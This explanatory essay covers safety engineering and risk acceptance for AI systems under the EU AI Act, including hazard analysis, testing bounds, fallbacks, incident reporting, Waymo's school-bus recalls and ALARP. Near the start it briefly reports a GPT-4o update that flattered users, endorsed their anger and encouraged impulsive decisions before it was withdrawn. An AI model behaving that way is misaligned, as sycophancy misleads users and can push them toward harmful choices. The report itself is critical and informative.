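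None of that software was AI in today's sense, but learning systems can get into similar loops with their own output. *What Article 15 actually asks for*, an article on the AI Act in the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded, gives the example of a screening tool that learns only from the candidates it put forward. If the tool wrongly rejects a group of people, it never receives the data that would correct the mistake.

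Updates can cause harm. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT then used. Three days later it began to withdraw the update because the model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training, and concluded that these had weakened the signal that limited flattery. The update had done well in standard tests, and OpenAI released it even though a few expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off. Unchanged software may also become less safe when its surroundings change, for example when a city installs a new type of road sign.

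Safety engineers call all of these systematic failures, because they come from the design. A sensor wearing out, by contrast, is a random failure. The University of York's *3. Understanding and controlling deviations from required behaviour*, part of its guidance on autonomous systems, asks developers to identify and mitigate both. A spare part protects well against random failures, since two sensors rarely wear out at the same moment. A second copy of the same software does not protect against systematic failures, because it will misread the same sign in the same fog, as will every other van in the fleet.

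### From hazards to causes

Engineers list the hazards, trace their causes, estimate the risks, choose measures to reduce them and test the result. After release, they monitor and correct the system, then use what they have learned to update the list and repeat the process. Article 9 of the AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to keep doing this for as long as the system is in use.

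Engineers might go through each function of the app that reads medicine labels to blind people, using a set of prompts to consider what would happen if the app did it too late, too much, too little or not at all. The app might read out too high a dose, give the right dose of the wrong medicine, or go silent halfway through a sentence. The chemical industry developed this technique, known as HAZOP, in the 1960s. A newer method, STPA, developed by Nancy Leveson at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, applies similar prompts to every command in a system, including those given by people. One prompt covers actions that stop too soon, such as when a car brakes for an obstacle but releases the brake too early. STPA suits AI because it also covers harm that occurs when nothing has broken.

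Engineers can trace the causes of a harm by drawing a fault tree, with the harm at the top and the events that would have to happen first below it. A patient takes a wrong dose if the app misreads the label and the patient has no other way of knowing the right dose. In the earlier example, the app gave 198 wrong doses in 100,000 uses. If one patient in five has no other way of knowing the right dose, regardless of the type of label, about 40 of those errors lead to a patient taking a wrong dose.

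But handwritten labels may be common on new or unusual prescriptions, which patients don't know by heart. If no patient can catch an error on a handwritten label, all 100 of those errors get through, along with about 20 of the 98 on printed labels. The total is then about 120, three times the first estimate. Multiplying probabilities is only valid if the events are independent, and safety calculations often wrongly assume that they are.

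The estimates also have to be added up, because Article 9 requires the residual risk to be acceptable for each hazard and for the system as a whole. If a system has fifty separate hazards that each injure someone once in a million uses, it will injure someone about once in 20,000 uses, which may be too often even if each hazard looks negligible by itself.

### Why a warning comes last

Under Article 9(5), in the European Commission's current text, the provider must first eliminate or reduce risks through design and development as far as technically feasible. For risks it cannot eliminate, it must add mitigation and control measures where appropriate. It must also give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. ISO/IEC Guide 51 lists protective measures in much the same order, and makers of industrial machinery have long followed it. They remove a sharp edge if they can, cover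 it with a guard if they can't, and rely on a warning sign only after that.

The makers of the label app could prevent most misreadings by having it scan the pharmacy's barcode and look up the prescription instead of interpreting print. For labels without a barcode, the app could compare each reading with the doses in which the medicine is sold. If the reading matches none of them, the app would withhold it and offer to call a pharmacist. The makers could also tell customers and pharmacists which labels the app reads badly.

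A warning leaves the hazard in place and relies on someone to avoid it every time. That person has to receive the warning, understand it, remember it and be able to act on it. If each step succeeds nine times in ten, the warning works about 66 per cent of the time. A software check that catches nine errors in ten works equally well when people are tired. Warnings also don't protect people who never see them, such as a pedestrian in front of a robotaxi.

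Providers still need to warn users about the risks that remain, because no design removes every risk. Article 9(5) reflects this by requiring information in every case but controls and training only "where appropriate". The provider also has to consider what knowledge and training it can expect of the deployer, since a note adequate for a hospital pharmacist may be useless to a patient at home.

Safety measures can create new hazards or interfere with one another. The barcode lookup fails without an internet connection, and customers may start to ignore the check against known doses if it raises too many false alarms. Article 9(4) therefore requires providers to consider how their measures interact, and engineers analyze each new measure the same way they analyzed the original design.

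### When stopping is dangerous

NIST's framework, as quoted in The Art of Service's compliance material, calls for a system that can "fail safely", particularly beyond the limits of its knowledge. How a system should fail safely depends on the task.

| Fallback | Where it works | Where it can be dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | A robot arm in a factory | A car on a level crossing, or a ventilator |
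| Continue with reduced ability | A car that slows down when one camera fails | Slow driving among much faster traffic |
| Switch to simple rules or an older version | A bank's fraud checks | The backup has the same fault as the main system |
| Refuse to answer | The label app, if a pharmacist is available | A patient who needs the medicine at once |
| Hand over to a person | A scan that a radiologist can read later | A driver who has seconds to react and wasn't watching |

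A car that stops as its fallback can still cause harm, depending on where it stops and what it does next. Cruise's robotaxi dragged a pedestrian while carrying out its fallback. A fallback that works for one car can also fail when hundreds of cars need it at the same time. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco put out traffic lights, and some of Waymo's robotaxis stopped at junctions and blocked traffic. Waymo said that its cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask remote staff for confirmation, and that a surge of requests had caused delays.

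Handing control to the driver has similar limits. UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping on motorways, normally gives the driver at least ten seconds to take over before the car begins to stop itself. At 130 kilometres an hour, the highest speed the regulation allows, the car covers about 360 metres in that time. The system must therefore be able to keep driving until the driver takes over. The University of York's *2.6.2 Defining safe system response to changes* says that handing control back is the safest response to some changes but unsafe for others.

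EU AI Regulation Decoded says providers should write down, for each type of failure, what the system does instead, who is notified and how accurate the fallback should be. It adds that an untested fallback is only an assumption. This is good advice because fallbacks run rarely, usually after something else has gone wrong, so engineers learn little about them from ordinary use.

### Situations nobody has thought of

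Traditional car-safety standards mainly cover faults, such as a short circuit or a programming error. ISO 21448, which the International Organization for Standardization published in 2022, covers cars that are dangerous although nothing is broken, for instance because a camera can't see well enough in low sun. It also covers foreseeable misuse by the driver. Engineers call its subject the "safety of the intended functionality", or SOTIF. The standard sorts driving situations by whether engineers know about them and whether the system behaves dangerously in them. For the van that reads speed-limit signs, the result might look like this.

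| | Safe | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | A clean sign in daylight | A sign in fog, which the software sometimes misreads |
| Unknown | An unusual foreign sign that nobody has tested but the software would read correctly | A "90" sticker on the back of a lorry, which the software would take for a road sign |

Engineers deal with the fog by improving the software, adding a sensor or keeping the van off foggy roads, and then test whether the change worked. To find problems like the sticker, which they don't know about in advance, they drive long distances on varied roads, generate unusual combinations in simulation and study other companies' accidents. Finding the sticker moves the situation into the known hazardous group, where engineers can work on it, but the van is no safer until they do. They aim to make both hazardous groups small enough that the remaining risk is acceptable.

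Statisticians can estimate how often unforeseen situations will turn up, even though no one can count them. I. J. Good published a method for this in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. Suppose engineers log 40 kinds of hazardous situation in 10,000 test trips, and 12 of them occur only once. The chance that the next trip will bring a kind they have never seen is roughly 12 in 10,000. If the number of kinds seen only once stays high as testing continues, the group of unknown hazardous situations is still large.

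In driving, the combined rate of rare hazards may stay high for a long time. If there are 10,000 different hazards and each occurs once in ten million miles, together they occur once every 1,000 miles, and fixing one reduces the total by only a hundredth of a per cent. A company can't make its cars safe by patching each of these problems as it appears, so it needs a system that behaves cautiously in any situation the system doesn't recognise, even if that makes the cars slower.

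### What a clean test proves

The 3/n rule of thumb gives an approximate 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate after n trials without a failure. Suppose a provider scans n medicine labels and the app reads every one correctly. If the scans are independent and the true rate of wrong doses is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 per cent. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n.

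With 3,000 clean scans, the bound is therefore about 1 in 1,000. An app with a higher failure rate would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of passing. The bound doesn't mean that the app will fail once in 1,000 uses, or that there is a 95 per cent probability that the true rate is lower.

Good systems can fail the test too. An app that fails on average once in 3,000 scans would pass only about 37 per cent of the time, and one that fails once in 10,000 about 74 per cent. A provider can allow for a few failures by planning a longer test.

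| Failures in the test | 95% upper bound | Scans needed to support 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | about 3,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | about 4,740 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | about 6,300 |
| 3 | 7.8/n | about 7,750 |

The bound applies only to the conditions in the sample. If 2 per cent of the 3,000 labels are handwritten, the test includes only 60 of them. Even if the system reads all 60 correctly, the provider can claim an error rate no better than 1 in 20 for handwriting, despite the excellent overall result. The scans also have to be independent. The provider learns little more from photographing the same 100 bottles 30 times each than from photographing them once.

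Article 9(8) requires providers to test high-risk systems against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that they have defined beforehand. The label app's provider might commit to zero wrong doses in 3,000 labels drawn at random from a stated group of pharmacies. Without an advance commitment, a provider could keep testing until a version passed by chance. If it tests 20 versions of the app, each with a true failure rate of 1 in 1,000, the chance that at least one passes is about 64 per cent. The article doesn't specify the threshold or the level of confidence, so a provider could set itself an easy test, though it would have to defend that choice to a regulator.

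Showing that a severe harm is rare takes a very large amount of testing. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, an American research institute, calculated in 2016 that self-driving cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that they kill no more often than human drivers, who then caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week in the autumn of 2025, according to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. At that pace, 275 million miles would take more than two and a half years, and Waymo would replace the software many times in that period. Strictly speaking, every update that changes how the car drives restarts the count. In practice, companies argue that most of the old evidence still applies, and they need to show why.

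### Watching a system after release

Since testing can't find everything, the AI Act also requires monitoring. Under the European Commission's *Article 72*, a provider of a high-risk system must actively and systematically collect and analyse data on how the system performs throughout its lifetime, including, where relevant, how it interacts with other AI systems. The effort has to be proportionate to the technology and its risks. According to the European Commission's *Recital 155*, monitoring is also needed because some systems continue to learn after sale. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for monitoring plans, three months before the first high-risk rules apply.

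Providers must report serious incidents. The Act defines these as incidents or malfunctions that lead to death or serious harm to health, serious harm to property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or breaches of the EU's fundamental-rights rules. Under the European Commission's *Article 73*, the provider must report as soon as it has established that its system caused the incident or that this is reasonably likely, and no later than 15 days after the provider (or in some cases the deployer) becomes aware of the incident. The limit is ten days if someone has died, and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The first report may be incomplete.

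The provider must then investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later inquiry into the causes. This matters because a quick software fix can overwrite the evidence.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes incident reports as an early-warning system and a way to hold providers accountable. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, still lists this guidance as a draft. Critics doubt that the reporting duty will cover enough incidents. The article *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* finds the Act vague about when an incident counts as serious. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, was reportable under the Act but that future incidents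 may not be.

Near misses are a bigger gap in the AI Act's reporting rules. An event that hurt nobody and damaged nothing usually falls outside the definition of a serious incident, however close it came to causing harm. Near misses are far more common than accidents and often have the same causes. American aviation has collected confidential reports of them since 1976. The AI Act leaves providers to find them through their own monitoring, with no general duty to report them to anyone else.

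### Waymo's school-bus recall

In the United States, drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and wait until the lights go off. From September 2025, Waymo's robotaxis sometimes stopped and then drove on too early. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted, the software already had a feature to keep the cars from getting in the way of "priority vehicles", including public buses and school buses. The feature had not caused this problem until a release dated 20 August changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. With the new predictions, a waiting car sometimes calculated that it was blocking the school bus, so it moved off.

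The designers' goal was reasonable but too loose, since it didn't give priority to staying stopped for a school bus. The fault appeared only when an update to another part of the software interacted with that goal. Waymo's cars had driven more than 100 million miles by July 2025, but those miles came before the update.

Waymo dates the first known case to 22 September, when a car slowed to five miles an hour for a school bus and then continued. Waymo's own monitoring detected this. WBHM's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* reports that a television station in Atlanta also showed a Waymo car driving around a school bus. NHTSA opened an investigation in October. Waymo's engineers found the cause that month while studying a rise in such events. On 30 October a company safety committee decided not to wait for the next regular release, and between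 5 and 17 November Waymo updated all 3,067 affected cars. The new software no longer prioritized keeping out of other vehicles' way over staying stopped for a school bus.

Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the fault and no collisions. The new release was in wide use for about nine weeks before Waymo finished the update. At two million miles a week, that is roughly one citation per 1.5 million miles, though many cases may have gone uncited. By the 3/n rule, a company would need about 4.5 million miles of ordinary driving to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one event that rare. Staging encounters with school buses on a test track or in simulation would probably have revealed the fault much sooner.

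The school district in Austin, Texas, counted 19 school bus passing violations and asked Waymo to stop driving while pupils were being picked up and dropped off. The district's lawyer wrote that five of them came after a letter of 5 November in which Waymo reassured the district about software updates, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. Waymo was still installing the fix until 17 November, so those five don't prove that it failed. On 24 November an NHTSA official emailed Waymo to ask whether it had paused service and fixed the software (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo announced a voluntary recall on 5 December, but no car had to go to a garage because every one already had the new software. The company refused to suspend service around schools, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal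 school bus passing* (2025).

The violations continued. Education Week (2026) reports that Austin had documented 23 by January, when the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) opened its own inquiry. The NTSB investigates accidents but doesn't regulate carmakers. Its preliminary account of one case, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes a different failure. On the clear, dry morning of 12 January, an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus that was loading pupils. The car sent remote staff a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out.

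Changing the priority rule could not have prevented this, because the car had stopped correctly and a person gave it the wrong answer. Five cars with human drivers also passed the bus, so the road would not have been safe without Waymo either. Still, starting by mistake could kill a child, while waiting unnecessarily delays the car by a few seconds. A safer design would therefore keep the car stopped while its sensors showed any sign of an extended stop arm, whatever the remote agent replied.

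On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened a further inquiry, covering 2,895 cars, into whether the recall had worked. *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that most of the incidents came after Waymo said it had finished the fix. This is a serious sign that the fix was inadequate, but the number of incidents alone doesn't show whether the rate rose or fell, which also depends on how often the cars met school buses. *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports that Waymo says it has had no school-bus citation since March 2026. If so, later changes may have helped.

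Waymo issued two more recalls later in November, days after California barred its cars from freeways (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*). They covered all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). One was for entering closed freeway lanes, and the other was for failing to stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. The second problem is similar enough to the school-bus problem that an engineer using STPA's prompt about actions that stop too soon could have listed both together.

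## How much risk reduction is enough?

Waymo could make its cars wait longer at every school bus, hire more people to answer the cars' queries, or keep the cars away from schools. Each step would reduce the risk and cost the company more, and somebody could always suggest another. A safety rule therefore needs a point at which a provider may stop adding precautions. Lawyers and engineers disagree about where that point should be.

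### Three standards and one case

Plain cost-benefit analysis requires a safety measure if preventing the harm is worth at least what the measure costs. ALARP, the British rule, requires the measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The feasibility standard requires every measure that is technically possible, whatever it costs.

If C is the yearly cost of a measure and B is the yearly value of the harm it prevents, cost-benefit analysis requires the measure when C ≤ B. ALARP requires it when C ≤ dB, where d is a "disproportion factor" greater than 1. The feasibility standard does not depend on C.

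Suppose a company's self-driving carts injure ten warehouse workers a year, and the company values preventing each injury at £200,000. (The Health and Safety Executive, or HSE, is Britain's workplace safety regulator. Its *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* gives £207,200, at 2003 prices, for a permanently incapacitating injury.) A better sensor would halve the injuries, and preventing five a year is worth £1m.

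| Yearly cost of the sensor | Cost-benefit analysis | ALARP with a factor of 3 | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| £800,000 | Required | Required | Required |
| £2m | Not required | Required | Required |
| £5m | Not required | Not required | Required |

If the sensor costs £2m, the company would pay £400,000 for each injury prevented, twice the value it puts on preventing one. Cost-benefit analysis therefore lets it leave the carts as they are, and five people a year are hurt whom the sensor would have protected. ALARP requires the company to buy the sensor, because it must spend up to £3m. If the sensor costs £5m, only the feasibility standard requires the purchase.

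These are yearly costs. If the £2m were a single payment for a sensor that lasts ten years, the cost would be about £200,000 a year, and all three standards would require the sensor.

The standards diverge more as a company adds measures, because each new measure has less harm left to prevent. Suppose the company can buy a series of improvements that each cost £800,000 a year and halve the remaining injuries.

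| Improvement | Injuries a year, before and after | Yearly benefit | Cost divided by benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 to 5 | £1m | 0.8 |
| Second | 5 to 2.5 | £500,000 | 1.6 |
| Third | 2.5 to 1.25 | £250,000 | 3.2 |
| Fourth | 1.25 to 0.625 | £125,000 | 6.4 |

A company that considers the improvements one at a time stops after the first under cost-benefit analysis and accepts five injuries a year. Under ALARP with a factor of 3, it stops after the second and accepts 2.5 injuries a year. Under the feasibility standard, it has no reason to stop until its engineers can find no further improvements.

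Whether an improvement passes the ALARP test can also depend on how the improvements are grouped. The first three together cost £2.4m and bring a benefit of £1.75m, a ratio of about 1.4, so they pass as a package even though the third fails alone. HSE's ALARP guidance favours the package, because it tells inspectors to compare each option, or combination of options, with the present situation and to expect the one that leaves the least risk without grossly disproportionate cost.

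Economists have a good argument for plain cost-benefit analysis. The £2m for the sensor might prevent twenty injuries if the company spent it on better loading ramps instead. But cost-benefit analysis doesn't require the company to spend its savings on ramps. The company may keep the money and leave its workers exposed to the risk.

### Gross disproportion in British law

ALARP goes back to *Edwards v. National Coal Board*, a 1949 case about whether a mine owner should have secured the roof and sides of an underground road. The Court of Appeal held that "reasonably practicable" requires less than "physically possible". The owner had to weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble of preventing it, and could refuse a measure only if these were in "gross disproportion" to the risk. One judge added that cost should count for less as the risk grows.

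The court didn't put a number on "gross", and HSE has no formula for it either. Its guidance on cost-benefit analysis records rules of thumb from its nuclear inspectors, who started from a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers. They used 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones. The choice of factor can decide whether a measure is required. With a factor of 10, the warehouse company would have to buy the sensor even at £5m.

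HSE says it leans towards safety like this because the court required it and because doing so partly makes up for errors in the calculations, which do more damage when the risk is high. The company's ability to pay doesn't count, because HSE applies the same rule to rich and poor firms. The company may include only costs that it has to bear itself and that are necessary for the measure, so it can't reject the sensor as too expensive based on the price of a luxury version.

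The company also has to check whether its answer holds if its assumptions change. At £5m, the sensor costs five times its benefit, which is over the limit of 3. If the carts really injure 20 people a year, perhaps because workers don't report every accident, the benefit doubles, the ratio falls to 2.5 and ALARP requires the sensor. HSE warns in its checklist that some estimates may be out by a factor of three or more, so an inspector would probably not accept the company's refusal on these figures.

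Most ALARP decisions don't involve this arithmetic. HSE's inspectors usually compare what a company does with recognised good practice, such as an approved code or a technical standard. If warehouses normally put barriers between carts and walkways, a company can't use its own calculation to justify leaving them out, unless it can show that something else works at least as well. This makes ALARP much easier to apply in an old industry than in a new one.

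### Intolerable, tolerable and broadly acceptable risks

A disproportion factor doesn't set an upper limit on risk, so a very dangerous activity could pass the test if making it safer were expensive enough. HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) therefore combines ALARP with three bands of risk.

| Band | Risk of death to one person in a year | What HSE expects |
|---|---|---|
| Intolerable | Above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for the public | Reduce the risk or stop, whatever the benefits, except in rare cases |
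| Tolerable | Between that limit and 1 in a million | Reduce the risk as low as reasonably practicable |
| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | Keep to good practice, and take any further step that is reasonably practicable |

The limit is ten times stricter for the public, on whom others impose the risk "in the wider interest of society". "Tolerable" is also weaker than "acceptable". Society will live with a tolerable risk for the sake of some benefit, provided somebody keeps it under control, though not everyone would agree to take it.

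A yearly risk of 1 in 1,000 is high, since it adds up to an almost 4 per cent chance of dying at work over a 40-year working life. HSE says the upper limits "rarely bite", because nearly all British industries have much lower risks. In the year to March 2000, accidents at work killed about 1 in 21,000 construction workers and about 1 in 390,000 service workers. *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which covers HSE's regulation of major chemical sites, says operators must reduce an intolerable risk "almost irrespective of cost", so British practice in this band comes close to the feasibility standard.

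The average risk can be low even when a few people face a high one. Suppose the carts kill one worker every 20 years in a workforce of 5,000. The average risk is 1 in 100,000 a year, well inside the tolerable band. But if only the 50 people who load the carts by hand are in danger, each runs a risk of 1 in 1,000 a year, which is the upper limit of that band. HSE therefore has companies assess the risk to a hypothetical person, such as the one most exposed, rather than rely on the average.

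HSE has a separate limit for disasters. It considers an accident that kills 50 or more people at a single industrial site intolerable if it is expected more often than once in 5,000 years. The limit comes from the oil and chemical plants on Canvey Island in the Thames estuary, where ministers judged the risk just tolerable after improvements. HSE warns that the limit may not suit other dangers, such as a burst dam or a crush in a stadium. Anyone applying it to AI would need to justify that use separately.

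HSE uses the bands to try to combine three kinds of rule, each of which it considers inadequate on its own. Fixed limits protect everyone equally, but regulators tend to enforce them by assuming the worst, which can make safety needlessly expensive. Weighing costs against benefits leaves out ethical objections and sets no maximum level of risk. Requiring everybody to use the best available technology would mean that furniture makers had to keep their workshops as clean as a medicines factory.

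British regulators still use this framework. The Office for Nuclear Regulation says the tolerability of risk is at the heart of its decisions, and the rail regulator, ORR, last reviewed its guidance, *Assessing whether risks on Britain's railways have been reduced SFAIRP*, in February 2025. (SFAIRP, "so far as is reasonably practicable", sets the same test as ALARP.) Some engineers, including Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, think industry handles the numbers badly. HSE itself calls its figures guidelines to interpret with common sense, and it has proposed them only for risks of death, so it has no equivalent for a harm such as a wrongly refused loan.

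### Safety integrity levels

To apply a limit on deaths, an engineer has to work out how reliable a particular brake or alarm must be. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, links the two with four safety integrity levels. Ron Bell of HSE, who chaired the International Electrotechnical Commission's working group on functional safety, set out the levels for protection systems when the standard was still a draft. Each level allows a tenth as many failures as the level below it.

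| Level | Chance that the safeguard fails when needed | Failure-free trials needed to support the upper figure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | about 30 |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | about 300 |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 |

The last column applies the 3/n rule and isn't part of the standard. For safeguards that work continuously, the standard instead limits how often dangerous failures occur, from fewer than one in 100,000 hours at level 1 to fewer than one in 100 million hours at level 4.

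Suppose a cart's driving software steers it at a worker once every five years, and a separate emergency brake has to stop it. If the brake fails, the worker dies. The company wants no more than one such death in 10,000 years. The brake may therefore fail at most (1/10,000) ÷ (1/5) = 1 in 2,000 times it is needed, which puts the brake in level 3. A target of one death in a million years would allow only one failure in 200,000, which is stricter than even level 4. The company would then have to add another independent safeguard or make the software go wrong less often.

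A higher level also requires more careful work. The standard grades design techniques from "highly recommended" to "not recommended" at each level, and it requires more fault tolerance as the level rises. In the draft that Bell describes, a complex level 4 safeguard had to keep working with two faults at once. Successful trials alone are therefore not enough to meet a level. Bell explains that engineers can't predict the failures of complex programmable systems as confidently as those of simple wiring, and that testing such systems is necessary but not sufficient.

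Machine learning makes this harder because nobody writes down the rules a neural network uses to recognise a person, so nobody can check them line by line. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 advises against using AI to correct faults at safety integrity levels 2 to 4. Engineers often deal with this by putting a simple safeguard around the AI. On the cart, a laser scanner can cut the power whenever something comes within two metres. The engineers then claim a safety integrity level only for the scanner, and the cart's software can be as complicated as they like. This doesn't work for a system that ranks job applicants, because no simple device can detect an unfair ranking.

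### What Article 9 requires

The EU's AI Act sets no bands, factors or levels of risk reduction for high-risk systems. Article 9(5) requires the remaining risk to be "judged to be acceptable", but does not specify who judges or how much risk is too much. This wording went through several versions.

| | Commission's draft (2021) | Parliament's amendments (2023) | Final Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remaining risk | "judged acceptable" | "reasonably judged to be acceptable" | "judged to be acceptable" |
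| Reduction through design | "as far as possible" | "as far as technically feasible", involving experts and outside stakeholders when relevant | "in as far as technically feasible" |
| Weighing measures against the system's benefits | Not mentioned | Included | Not mentioned |

Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023), in *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act*, argued that the Commission's draft was unworkable because it left no room for cost. They based this on experience with EU medical device law, which used the same phrase, "as far as possible". In 2010 the Commission objected to an international standard that treated the phrase as a version of ALARP. Standards writers then made clear that in Europe manufacturers had to reduce risks without "room for economic considerations".

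Device certification bodies reported that nobody knew any longer where to stop reducing risk. Some consultants advised manufacturers to keep weighing costs but put the analysis in a separate document. Fraser and Bello y Villarino concluded that a rule that ignores cost can make companies less honest about cost. They preferred Parliament's version and suggested "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP) as a compromise.

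The final Act includes Parliament's phrase "technically feasible" but omits "reasonably" and the reference to stakeholders. In *Risk, reasonableness, and residual harm under the EU AI Act*, Teichmann (2026) interprets the result as ALARP, based partly on the phrase "an appropriate balance" in Article 9(4) and on the EU's legal principle of proportionality.

The text gives this reading only modest support. It never mentions cost or disproportion. The balance in Article 9(4) is between the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, not between safety and money. "Technically feasible" most naturally means what engineers can do, regardless of cost.

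The best evidence for considering cost is Article 9(3), which in the European Commission's current text limits the duty to risks that "may be reasonably mitigated or eliminated" through design or technical information. "Reasonably" usually involves some weighing of effort against result. But this wording only determines which risks the duty covers. Cheap steps such as lower speeds can reasonably reduce the risk that a cart hits someone, so that risk is covered. Article 9(5), read literally, then requires every technically feasible reduction through design, including the £5m sensor.

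Read literally, Article 9(3) also excludes from Article 9 any risk that nobody can reasonably reduce, so the provider doesn't have to judge whether that risk is acceptable. This might exempt the worst risks. The reference to technical information makes this less likely, since a provider can nearly always reduce a risk a little by telling deployers about it.

Jan-Frederick Göhsl of the University of Münster departs furthest from the feasibility standard in *Risk Management under the AI Act* (2025). He takes a law and economics approach to the article and favours plain cost-benefit analysis, followed by a check of the remaining risk against the system's usefulness to society. He points out that supporting innovation is one of the Act's stated aims, and takes "technically feasible" to mean only that providers should build safety into the design. This reading gives the words "in as far as" almost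 no effect, and the final text left out Parliament's proposal to weigh measures against a system's benefits.

In the warehouse example, Göhsl's reading would let the company stop once it was spending £1m a year, and Teichmann's would let it stop at about £3m if the factor is 3. The literal reading sets no spending limit. It fits the words best, but a court might well soften it, because EU judges interpret legislation in the light of proportionality. Courts won't have a case to decide for some time, because these duties do not apply yet.

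### A European standard without a number

Companies had hoped that technical standards would define how much risk reduction is enough. Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are writing a risk management standard for the Act, provisionally numbered prEN 18228. The draft, *AI Risk Management* (2026), requires providers to establish objective criteria for which risks are acceptable, "but does not specify acceptable risk levels". It defines acceptable risk as the level that people accept in a given context "based on the current values of society".

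The draft went out for comment in May 2026. The standards catalogue gives a publication date of 30 March 2027, and the text may change before then. Publication alone won't give the standard legal effect, but if the Commission then cites it in the EU's Official Journal, authorities will have to presume that a provider who follows it complies with the matching parts of the Act. Two makers of warehouse carts could then both follow the standard even if one tolerated twice as many injuries as the other, provided each had set its criteria properly and could defend them.

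Leaving the number out makes sense partly because the same standard has to cover exam marking, surgery and power grids, and no single figure could suit them all. Fraser and Bello y Villarino also doubt that standards bodies, which consist largely of industry insiders with little experience of human rights, have the legitimacy to decide how much harm the public should accept. The draft avoids that problem by leaving the decision to the provider, but the provider has a financial interest in the answer.

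### Can rights have a price?

The Act counts damage to fundamental rights as harm, but there is no standard monetary value for being wrongly refused a job because of one's sex. Critics of cost-benefit analysis think it would be wrong to set one, because a company could then treat discrimination as a running cost.

EU law already blocks some of these trade-offs. In the 1990 *Dekker* case, the European Court of Justice held that an employer could not use the financial loss of hiring a pregnant applicant to justify rejecting her. The draft standard likewise separates absolute rights, which nobody may ever limit, from qualified rights, which the law allows others to interfere with under certain conditions. It adds that someone can interfere with a right without causing any loss. For example, a company that secretly reads a worker's messages violates her privacy even if she never finds out.

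Defenders of valuation reply that people misunderstand figures such as the £1,336,800 (in 2003 prices) that HSE's checklist assigns to preventing a death. The figure is used to compare small reductions in risk spread over many people, and it doesn't entitle anyone to kill for that sum. If a measure reduces each of 100,000 people's risk of death by 1 in 100,000, it prevents one death on average and is worth about £13 a person. A company that refuses to use such figures still values injuries implicitly when it buys one sensor and rejects another.

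That reply works for injuries, where the victims are unknown in advance and everyone shares the risk, but much less well when the same group loses every time. If one hiring tool wrongly rejects one applicant in 100 at random and another wrongly rejects the same number, all of them women, the totals are equal but only the second tool discriminates. HSE's framework suggests the workable compromise of setting limits that apply whatever the benefit and weighing costs only within them.

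### When nobody knows the probability

All these methods except the feasibility standard need an estimate of risk, and for many AI systems nobody has a good one. If a system's yearly risk of death to a member of the public is between 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 2 million, the system could fall in any of HSE's three bands. *Regulating Uncertainty* (Carey, 2025) argues that for general-purpose models the AI Act has made this uncertainty part of the law instead of resolving it.

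The problem is worst for rare disasters. HSE's checklist gives the example of a chemical plant where an explosion would kill 20 people and injure 340. Analysts put the chance at 1 in 100,000 a year. Over the plant's 25-year life, the calculated benefit of eliminating the danger is only £9,283. Even with a disproportion factor of 10, the company need spend no more than about £93,000. If the true chance is 1 in 1,000, the benefit is £928,300 before any factor is applied, so an error of that size matters far more than the choice of factor.

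HSE first requires good practice, regardless of the risk estimates. If a technology is so new that good practice may not exist yet, HSE asks for a further assessment of the risk, which again requires the missing estimate.

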